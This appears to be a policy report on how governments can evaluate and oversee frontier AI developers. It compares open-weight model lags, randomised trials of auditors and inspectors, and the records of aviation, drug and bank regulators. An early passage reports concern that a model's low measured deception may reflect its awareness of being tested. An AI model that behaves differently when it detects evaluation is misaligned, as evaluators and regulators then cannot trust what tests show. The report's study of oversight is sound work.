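Deeper access is the best available remedy. Fine-tuning on correct answers can recover a hidden ability, and reasoning traces sometimes show that a model suspects it is being tested. Neither works as well for conduct, because training a model to behave differently changes the behavior evaluators wanted to observe. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Company records of how a model behaves with real customers would help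 settle such doubts, but a government can get them only after release, and only with the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

### What a government can learn without cooperation

A government that gets nothing from the companies can still test their public products and download open-weight models. With an open-weight model, it can do almost everything a company could do with its own: remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model, inspect its internals and run as many attempts as it can afford. CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers in April 2026. UK AISI estimates that the 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Claude Opus would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

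How much tests of open-weight models reveal about closed models depends on how far behind the open ones are. In July 2026, UK AISI compared the two on its cyber ranges and on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each task. On the narrow tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the main range it matched those released just under seven months earlier. The institute is less confident in the range result because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

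Other estimates vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at general ability.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, tests during 2025 | several | cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | about 8 |
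| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, undated | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | about 3 |

The developer's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about two months behind the frontier, a smaller gap than CAISI estimated. The CAISI estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that were not public. A government that relied on published scores would have misjudged the model, even though anyone can download it.

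An average score can also obscure an early success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on the main range, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, only about three months after GPT-5.5 had done so three times in ten.

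Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January. A government without the company's cooperation can test the public version that day, with its safeguards in place. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a comparable open-weight model would appear between May and August. Two weeks of tests would then show what a model of that ability can do without safeguards, giving the government results between mid-May and mid-August. By then, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best closed models would have time horizons 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as in January. The delay would be longer if counted from the day the company finished the model, since companies use new models internally before releasing them.

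A government can test open-weight models as soon as attackers can get them. That is early enough for some purposes, such as warning hospitals and banks about attackers who use these models, but far too late for licensing. Testing open-weight models also can't show officials how well a particular closed model's safeguards work, what its developer left out of a safety report, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

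## Randomised trials with inspectors, auditors and public-sector recruits

UK AISI has more staff than CAISSI and has published more discoveries of flaws, but this does not show that the larger staff is the reason. Companies may give UK AISI more time with their models, or CAISSI may keep its findings secret. Nobody can observe what CAISSI would have found with a hundred more engineers. Economists deal with this problem by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the extra resources or the new rules. They have done this with pollution auditors, pollution inspectors and applicants for public jobs.

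### What random assignment adds

When researchers compare two groups, one of which has received some treatment,

observed difference = effect of the treatment + difference that would have existed anyway.

Counts and rankings don't separate the effect of oversight from differences that already existed. Suppose half of a region's factories emit 300 units of pollution each and half emit 100, and an extra inspection cuts any factory's emissions by 50. If the regulator sends its extra inspectors to the dirty factories, those factories then emit 250 units each while the others emit 100, so inspection appears to raise pollution by 150 units. If a coin toss decides which factories get the extra inspection, both groups contain roughly the same mix. The inspected factories then average about 150 units and the rest about 200, a difference close to the true effect of 50. The larger the groups, the less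 likely it is that chance puts most of the dirty factories in one of them.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful randomised trial supports a claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting, and that extending the claim requires separate knowledge of why the treatment worked. This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI oversight, since the best trials took place in Indian factories and poor Mexican towns.

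### When the plant no longer chooses its auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits but some of the country's dirtiest rivers. Since 1996 a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules included good safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping the measurements.

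Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was the 473 plants in two regions that had to have a private audit. Chance put 233 of them under the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
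- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

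Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
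| Readings within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the particulate limit, whereas the re-checks found 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Greater skill does not explain the improvement. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. Within the same firm, audits under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit. A capacity measure based on a register of qualified auditors would have scored both systems the same.

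Plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and the increase could easily be due to chance. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which the board punished most severely. These plants were so far above the limit that they could pollute much less and still exceed it. The estimate for pollution is also less certain than the one for honest reporting. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants responsible had long records of violations.

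The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most, since every plant under the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute that took part in the research.

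The closest later evidence comes from Italy, which in 2011 stopped letting mayors appoint their own towns' auditors and began to draw them at random. The change reached different towns at different times, creating a natural experiment, a real event that assigns treatment almost as if by chance. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns under the new rule ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they collected more tax. The gains were largest where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors. They were also larger where the auditors were more expert, so independence seems to do more when the overseer knows the subject.

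### Whether AI audits have a true reading to re-check

In Gujarat, a second team could take water from the same outlet and measure the same chemical. Some claims in an AI audit are just as easy to check. For example, a second auditor with the same logs should reach the same answer about whether the company ran the test its safety policy required before release. A test score is in one way easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a stored version of a model does not change between visits as a factory's waste does. To repeat the test, the second team needs the same model version, tasks, scaffold and token budget.

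Estimates of the most dangerous things a model could do depend so much on the token budget that two honest evaluators can report very different results. Gujarat's bonus formula treated any gap between the auditor and the re-check as the auditor's error. Applied to AI, it would punish the evaluator with less computing power. A fairer rule would compare only teams with equal time, access and computing power. It would also count a danger that only the re-check found as the auditor's error, but not one that only the auditor found, because the auditor may simply have been better.

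Planted flaws avoid part of this problem because the official who planted a flaw knows it is there. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract of this kind, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and watches whether the monitor reports it. They regarded re-checks as a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies on its own. Dangerous abilities don't vary in this way, so AI regulators would probably need re-checks to verify records and scores, and planted flaws to test the search for dangers.

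Re-checks would also have to be more frequent. A Gujarat audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a re-check, a dishonest team auditing 15 plants would have only a 3.5% chance of avoiding re-checks all year. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients a year would have a 64% chance. A regulator should therefore re-check nearly every frontier audit, which would be affordable. Five re-checks a year would take about 6% of CAISSI's $10 million budget, based on the earlier estimate of $121,000 in staff costs for six people working three weeks on each.

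### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of private evaluators with comparable expertise, so random assignment would often send a company the auditor it would have chosen anyway, and auditors would know they were likely to audit the same companies again.

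Choosing auditors at random may matter less than taking the choice away from the company. Three competent auditors would be enough if someone else appointed and paid them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that public appointment would reduce conflicts of interest but add bureaucracy, which could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Private auditors may also see less evidence than a public body would, and some may need security clearances. A publicly appointed auditor can still have a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services.

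*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that clients may pay auditors directly and relies more on disclosure. It proposes publishing the terms of such audits, barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. This is realistic about the shortage of experts, but the Gujarat trial gives reason to doubt that these safeguards would be enough. Certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion had not made auditors there honest while the plants were paying them.

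The best argument on the other side is that a well-known AI evaluator has more reputation to lose from a false report than one of dozens of small environmental firms. Duflo and colleagues agree that a concentrated market can improve incentives, but add that American financial history shows concentration alone does not keep reports reliable. They also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. This seems right for AI, because evaluators have to learn a lot about a company's systems before they can test anything. These choices will become practical questions in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

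### When more inspections change little

The same four economists ran a second trial in Gujarat alongside the first, this time with the board's own inspectors. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The extra inspections went to 481 plants chosen at random, not by the board, and the other 479 had the usual number. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. A scientist and an environmental engineer carried out each visit.

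Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that roughly doubling the number of inspections increased plants' compliance only slightly. Anyone who counted inspections would have concluded that the regulator's capacity had doubled. The plants already had working equipment that would have cut pollution sharply, but most still did not use it.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the research team's own summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains why. Extra visits found many more plants slightly above the limit, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit, because inspectors were already visiting those often. The board also rarely punished ordinary violations. Its records from the period of the trials show that it threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, and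 in more than 70% where the plant was over ten times the limit. The trial doubled the chance of inspection mainly for plants whose expected penalty in the deterrence formula was close to zero, so it stayed close to zero even after doubling.

Duflo and colleagues then modelled how the board chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections the board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This figure is less secure than the trial result because it depends on assumptions about how regulators and plants behave. But a trial in Paraguay also suggests that officials are good at choosing whom to monitor. Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *The State of Science*, describe how ministries gave agricultural advisers phones that recorded their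 location. The phones raised the share of farmers visited in the past week from 27% to 36% among advisers whose supervisors had picked them out for monitoring, but made no real difference among the others.

The inspection trial suggests that governments should not hire people to test frontier AI without deciding how to act on their results. Doubling a testing body's staff hours may change very little if it cannot delay a release and companies already know about the flaws it reports, or if the new staff mostly repeat tests that the company has already run.

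The case for leaving officials free to choose their targets is weaker for AI than for pollution. Gujarat's board had years of visits to draw on when it listed suspected polluters. An AI agency can easily visit all of the few frontier developers, so it mainly has to choose which abilities and safeguards to test, and nobody has a long record of which abilities prove dangerous or which safeguards fail. It would be sensible to spend most staff time on the dangers experts fear and a smaller share on randomly chosen tests, which might reveal something the experts had not considered.

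The extra visits in the trial used the same methods as before, so the trial does not show that better inspectors would make no difference. A plant's record for a whole year was based on a few spot checks of about thirty minutes. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and Microeconomic Insights suggests instruments that continuously send readings to the regulator. A week of tests before an AI model's release is also a spot check. For AI, the nearest equivalent to continuous instruments would be regular access to a company's records of how its models behave in use.

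### Higher pay and better applicants

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied recruitment, whereas neither Gujarat trial changed who did the work. Mexico's government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities, to find gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the programme advertised the jobs in 106 places in the summer of 2011, randomly assigning 65 to offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 to offer 3,750. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

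Applicants at the better-paid sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. That is about three points on the usual IQ scale, so an applicant from a high-wage site would outscore one from a low-wage site about 55% of the time. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs. Their public-service motivation was slightly higher too, by 0.09 standard deviations, although governments sometimes worry that high salaries attract people who care only about money.

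The researchers then chose at random which qualified applicants would receive offers. The higher wage raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points from 42.9%, though Dal Bó and Finan later gave a slightly smaller gap, 55% against 42%. The higher wage helped most with unattractive posts. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 points, while at the higher wage distance made almost no difference. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a labour supply elasticity of around 2, meaning a 10% rise in pay increases the number of willing recruits by about 20%.

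That number doesn't apply to AI specialists. Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, which was between the two salaries offered. The same one-third rise would take UK AISI's top salary from £145,000 to about £193,000, or roughly $260,000. For an engineer with a $1 million offer from a developer, that would still be only about a quarter of the alternative. The rise could matter much more to a university researcher or a security consultant, whose other options are closer to the government's offer. Even if 100 specialists all earned the maximum, the rise would cost £4.8 million a year before pensions and taxes, only about 7% of the institute's budget.

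The result on motivation probably applies to hiring AI specialists better than the one on numbers does. A government that pays them somewhat more need not expect less public-spirited applicants, although the trial did not test salaries anywhere near those at AI companies. It also did not follow the new agents into their jobs, and J-PAL points out that abler applicants may not perform better once hired, since management and later incentives also matter. Exam scores could be a poor guide to performance in AI testing, where the scarce skill is experience of frontier models rather than general intelligence. Ministries may also not be free to pay more. IGC's *Rewarding bureaucrats*, a brief on later research, notes that strict rules often limit what public employers can offer.

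### Trials with AI evaluators

No one seems to have run a comparable trial with AI evaluators or the officials who oversee AI companies. Randomised trials in the AI literature mostly test whether AI tools help people do other work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for example, reviews trials of coding assistants, software that writes doctors' notes, and tools that support clinical decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises on how to compare people with and without an AI tool.

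A trial that assigned different rules to different developers would be nearly useless because there are too few developers. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three for a new audit system. Even if all three then improved more than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers could get a much larger sample by randomising individual tests. An agency could plant flaws in open-weight models, hire private testers, and randomise whether a tester's next contract depends on the agency or on someone playing the developer. If testers who depended on the developer reported 40% of the flaws and the others 60%, the trial would need about 95 tests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each team did several tests, because results from the same team tend to be similar.

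Staff would cost about $2.6 million if two people spent a week on each test, at IFP's assumed $350,000 per person per year. That is a quarter of CAISSI's budget but about 3% of UK AISI's. The same design could compare shallow with deep access, or small with large token budgets. But the agency would have to keep the two groups apart. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at one plant under the old system began to report more accurately at other plants under that system, and testers who suspected planted flaws would probably report more accurately too.

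## The record of regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks

American regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks have overseen complicated businesses for a century or more, whereas randomised trials cover a year or two and a few hundred factories or job applicants. Investigators have also studied some of the regulators' decisions in great detail. This history bears on questions that AI agencies are too new to answer from their own experience, such as what happens when officials leave most of the checking to the company. It is weaker evidence than a trial, because the differences in the rules companies faced were seldom random. Frontier AI also differs from each of these industries, which limits the comparison.

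| | Aircraft | Medicines | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one decision | about five years for a major design | 19 months on average in 2001 | an examination every 12 or 18 months | often days or weeks before a release |
| Companies | one American maker of large airliners | hundreds | thousands | a handful |
| Agreed tests | numerical limits on the chance of failure | controlled clinical trials | a rating with six parts | none that all governments accept |
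| Power to stop the activity | yes | yes | yes | not at UK AISI or CAISSI |
| US federal oversight since | 1926 | 1906 | 1863 | 2023 |

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

Airlines cannot fly a new aircraft design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its foreign equivalent certifies it. US law allows the FAA to delegate part of the checking to the regulated company or another private body. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own paid employees examines designs and makes official findings on the FAA's behalf.

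Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then asked a team of its own staff and experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

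Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of whom were new to the work. The same few engineers had to supervise the unit and make the decisions the FAA had kept for itself. The FAA let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start. It handed over more as the work went on, including safety documents it had first kept for a piece of software called MCAS.

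The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. Boeing added the MCAS software so that the new aircraft would still handle like the old ones, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds, where it had to act much more aggressively. According to the FAA (2021), the two most important faults were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

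The FAA could not easily have discovered this from the documents it received. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version, and it scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for an older 737. The analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed reached the FAA only when the aircraft was ready for official flight tests, too late to influence the design. The FAA received a summary of that analysis, and the important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal files. The draft pilot manual had described MCAS, but that information was removed, so the FAA board that sets pilot training did not fully know about the software either. Some FAA staff may have heard more in briefings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find out what those briefings contained.

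Agreed numerical standards did not prevent the problem. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", so it had to show that the probability was no more than one in 10 million. Its calculation multiplied the chance of a malfunction by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. The software and its sensor therefore only had to meet a standard of about one in 10,000. The reviewers noted that the industry did not usually apply the rule this way. An experienced official with time to read the analysis might well have objected, but by then the FAA had handed the safety documents to Boeing's unit.

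The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached harsher conclusions. Its *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and conflicted representation among the report's main themes. "Conflicted representation" refers to Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a runaway tail surface in four seconds. The committee found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the slow response and did not report it to the agency.

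The FAA had strong legal powers throughout, and people with a duty to the FAA had the crucial information, but that information did not reach FAA officials. Boeing's procedures required members of the unit to try to settle a problem internally before involving FAA experts, and to file a summary of any technical conversation with those experts. The FAA had already found through its own interviews that members of the unit were under undue pressure, and it had ordered Boeing to correct this. Their position was similar to that of the Gujarat auditors whom factories chose and paid, except that Boeing could also decide their promotions.

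Delegation is not always a mistake. Most aviation authorities use it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. Accidents on US airlines killed one passenger in the decade before the review, when the FAA was delegating heavily. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded that the system was sound and that dismantling it would do more harm than good. The review team believed that FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is an informed judgement about something that did not happen, but it is plausible because an engineer can spot a fault such as reliance on one sensor from a diagram.

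It is therefore useful to ask which parts of the checking a regulator must keep. Other aviation authorities have published criteria for this, usually how critical a feature is, how new it is and what past experience suggests. MCAS should have qualified as new because it differed in important ways from a version on an earlier Boeing tanker. Someone at the regulator has to know enough to recognise when a feature is new, and the company has to tell the regulator when a design changes.

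### What changed after the crashes

The FAA lifted its ban on MAX flights in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they indicated a problem. The following month Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings about certain critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also sets penalties for managers who pressure those employees.

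These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not properly trained and supervised its workers, and that the FAA, through its audits, had failed to make the company fix a recurring problem. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft that the member thought did not meet the standard. Investigators had described similar pressure in 2019, before the new law was passed.

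The FAA also still delegates work to Boeing, whose permission to act for the agency runs until 2028. Since 2019 FAA inspectors had made the final check of every new MAX themselves, but in September 2025 they began to share this work with Boeing, each side taking alternate weeks. This also lets the FAA compare results. If its inspectors consistently find more defects in their weeks than Boeing finds in its own, the FAA will know that it handed back too much.

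Frontier AI oversight already depends on a kind of delegation, though no law set it up. Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, and officials repeat or extend a few of them. AI agencies may be better staffed for this than the FAA was, since it had 24 engineers for Boeing alone, while UK AISI has over 100 technical staff for a handful of developers. But the FAA began with full authority and chose what to delegate, so it could take back the final checks when it lost confidence in Boeing. UK AISI and CAISI have no such authority, and companies decide what they may check.

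The faster pace of AI development also makes oversight harder for AI agencies. Boeing and the FAA had almost five years, and the documents still did not reflect changes to MCAS. An AI developer can change a model in the few weeks between an evaluator's test and the release, and it has no equivalent of a certification plan to update. Requiring developers to tell evaluators about every significant change after testing would add little work and would address the failure that mattered most in the MCAS case, but it would not make up for the lack of agreed tests. FAA engineers could in principle have compared Boeing's figure with a limit of one in ten million, but nobody has set such a limit for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

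### What user fees bought the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its main task, reviewing new drugs, in its own hands rather than delegating it to companies, but by the late 1980s it had too few people to do the work. New drugs waited years for a decision, and patients' groups and companies complained. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA when they apply for approval. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines. The FDA could spend the fees only on drug reviews, and it could collect them only if Congress kept up the agency's ordinary funding, so legislators could not use the fees to replace taxes.

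| Year | Years since the law | Staff, targets and results |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | –1 | reviews take 33 months on average |
| 1992 | 0 | about 1,300 staff work on drug reviews |
| 1994 | 2 | first target: 55% of new applications reviewed on time |
| 1997 | 5 | about 600 more staff; target of 90% within 12 months; Congress shortens the standard deadline to 10 |
| 2001 | 9 | reviews take 19 months on average |

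The review times come from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the information on the 1997 change in the deadline comes from Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review times are longer than the deadlines because a deadline covers one round of review, and the FDA often asks a company for more evidence and then starts another round.

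The FDA, already an established agency, used secure new funding from company fees to increase its review staff by nearly half in five years. Within a decade, its reviews took about 40% less time. The fees probably explain much of the improvement, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and companies may also have learned to submit better applications. *Approval Times for New Drugs*, a 2003 paper by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that reviews were faster when the FDA had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. This suggests that the fees sped up reviews by paying for more staff, rather than by making companies the agency's customers.

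Congress gave the FDA time to hire. It set no target for the first year, then raised in steps the share of applications the FDA had to finish on time, from 55% to 90% over four years. AI agencies have rarely had such a gradual start. The EU AI Office, for example, had to prepare to enforce its rules from the date set in the AI Act, whether or not it had filled its posts.

In absolute terms, the FDA added about 120 people a year, roughly three times as many as the technical staff UK AISI gained each year up to August 2025. The FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938, and it had experienced managers and a settled view of what a good clinical trial looks like. Universities already trained people to run and assess such trials. An AI institute has to develop its tests while it teaches people to use them. The FDA's record therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how quickly funding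 can build this kind of capacity, except that AI agencies are small, which makes it easier for them to double their staff.

The fee for a drug application that includes clinical data was $100,000 in the first year and is now over $4 million. A fee of that size would hardly deter AI developers, since a frontier developer can pay a single engineer more. If developers paid it for each of 15 models a year, the fees would raise over $60 million, or six times CAISI's annual budget.

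Persuading AI developers to pay fees would be harder than persuading drug companies was. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the drug's patent keeps running in the meantime, so every month of delay costs money. Drug companies supported the fees because they expected faster decisions. AI developers can release their models whether or not UK AISI or CAISI has finished testing, so they would gain little by paying for larger testing teams. User fees therefore fit a licensing system much better than a voluntary one. They can also threaten a regulator's independence. Harvard Magazine reports that critics of the 1992 law thought it would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it judged. An AI agency that drew most of its income from three developers would be more vulnerable to one of them withdrawing than the FDA is with hundreds of drug companies.

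### Approvals just before a deadline

In return for the money, the FDA accepted deadlines, and Carpenter suspected that the deadlines had changed its decisions. He, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008.

After 1992, drug approvals began to cluster in the last weeks before a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the final two months before their deadlines with those approved at other times. For each kind of later problem, the table shows the odds ratio, which is the odds for drugs approved in those two months divided by the odds for the rest.

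| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The ends of the confidence interval would correspond to 2.6% and 36%.

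FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data, repeated the analysis and stood by their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a fuller study Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before deadlines. The direction of the effect has held up better than its exact size, which is uncertain, and the first paper's odds ratios are probably best treated as rough.

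Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so they are the ones still under review when the deadline approaches. Their later problems would then come from the drugs themselves, not from haste. This may explain some of the problems, but the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which must have been difficult too.

Carpenter models approval as a decision about when to stop testing, which helps explain why a deadline could do harm. In the earlier invented example, a skilled agency approves a model after three clean rounds of tests, with a 0.7% risk that it is dangerous. A deadline that leaves time for only one round raises that risk to 4.3%. The agency's staff are as skilled as before, but its average review time is shorter, so a government that judged it by speed alone would conclude that its capacity had grown.

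In AI, the developer usually sets the deadline by choosing a release date, and evaluators may get less than a week. The pressure on them is probably stronger than at the FDA, where officials could legally miss the target and the drug stayed off the market in the meantime. Comparable evidence about AI will be hard to collect. Carpenter's group had half a century of approvals and a public record of withdrawals, but AI developers replace their models within months, often before anyone can trace harm to a particular one.

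### Two bank supervisors with the same rulebook

American bank examinations show whether two regulators with the same powers would decide differently, because two sets of officials take turns examining the same banks. The aircraft and drug records don't allow this comparison. Examiners inspect a bank's records and loans, meet its managers, and give it a rating from 1 (the best) to 5 that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and prevent it from merging or opening branches.

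A simple comparison of state and federal ratings would be misleading, since banks can choose which regulators they deal with and a weak bank may look for a lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a way round this. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2014.) A law of 1994 let state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations in one year. They changed places every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The timetable did not depend on how the bank was doing, so the rotation works as a natural experiment. In simplified form, the statistical model was

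rating = the bank's usual rating + national conditions that quarter + *f* (if the examiner is federal) + error,

where *f* is the difference that a federal examiner makes. The data covered 6,626 banks and 45,102 ratings between 1996 and 2010.

On a scale of 1 to 5, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Most ratings hardly move, and this gap is about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating rose and fell as the two took turns examining it. The gap was widest for management quality, which leaves the most room for judgement, and narrowest for liquidity.

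Banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal examiners, and some of these figures began to change in the two quarters before the federal team arrived. Any effect of this preparation would make federal ratings look milder, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

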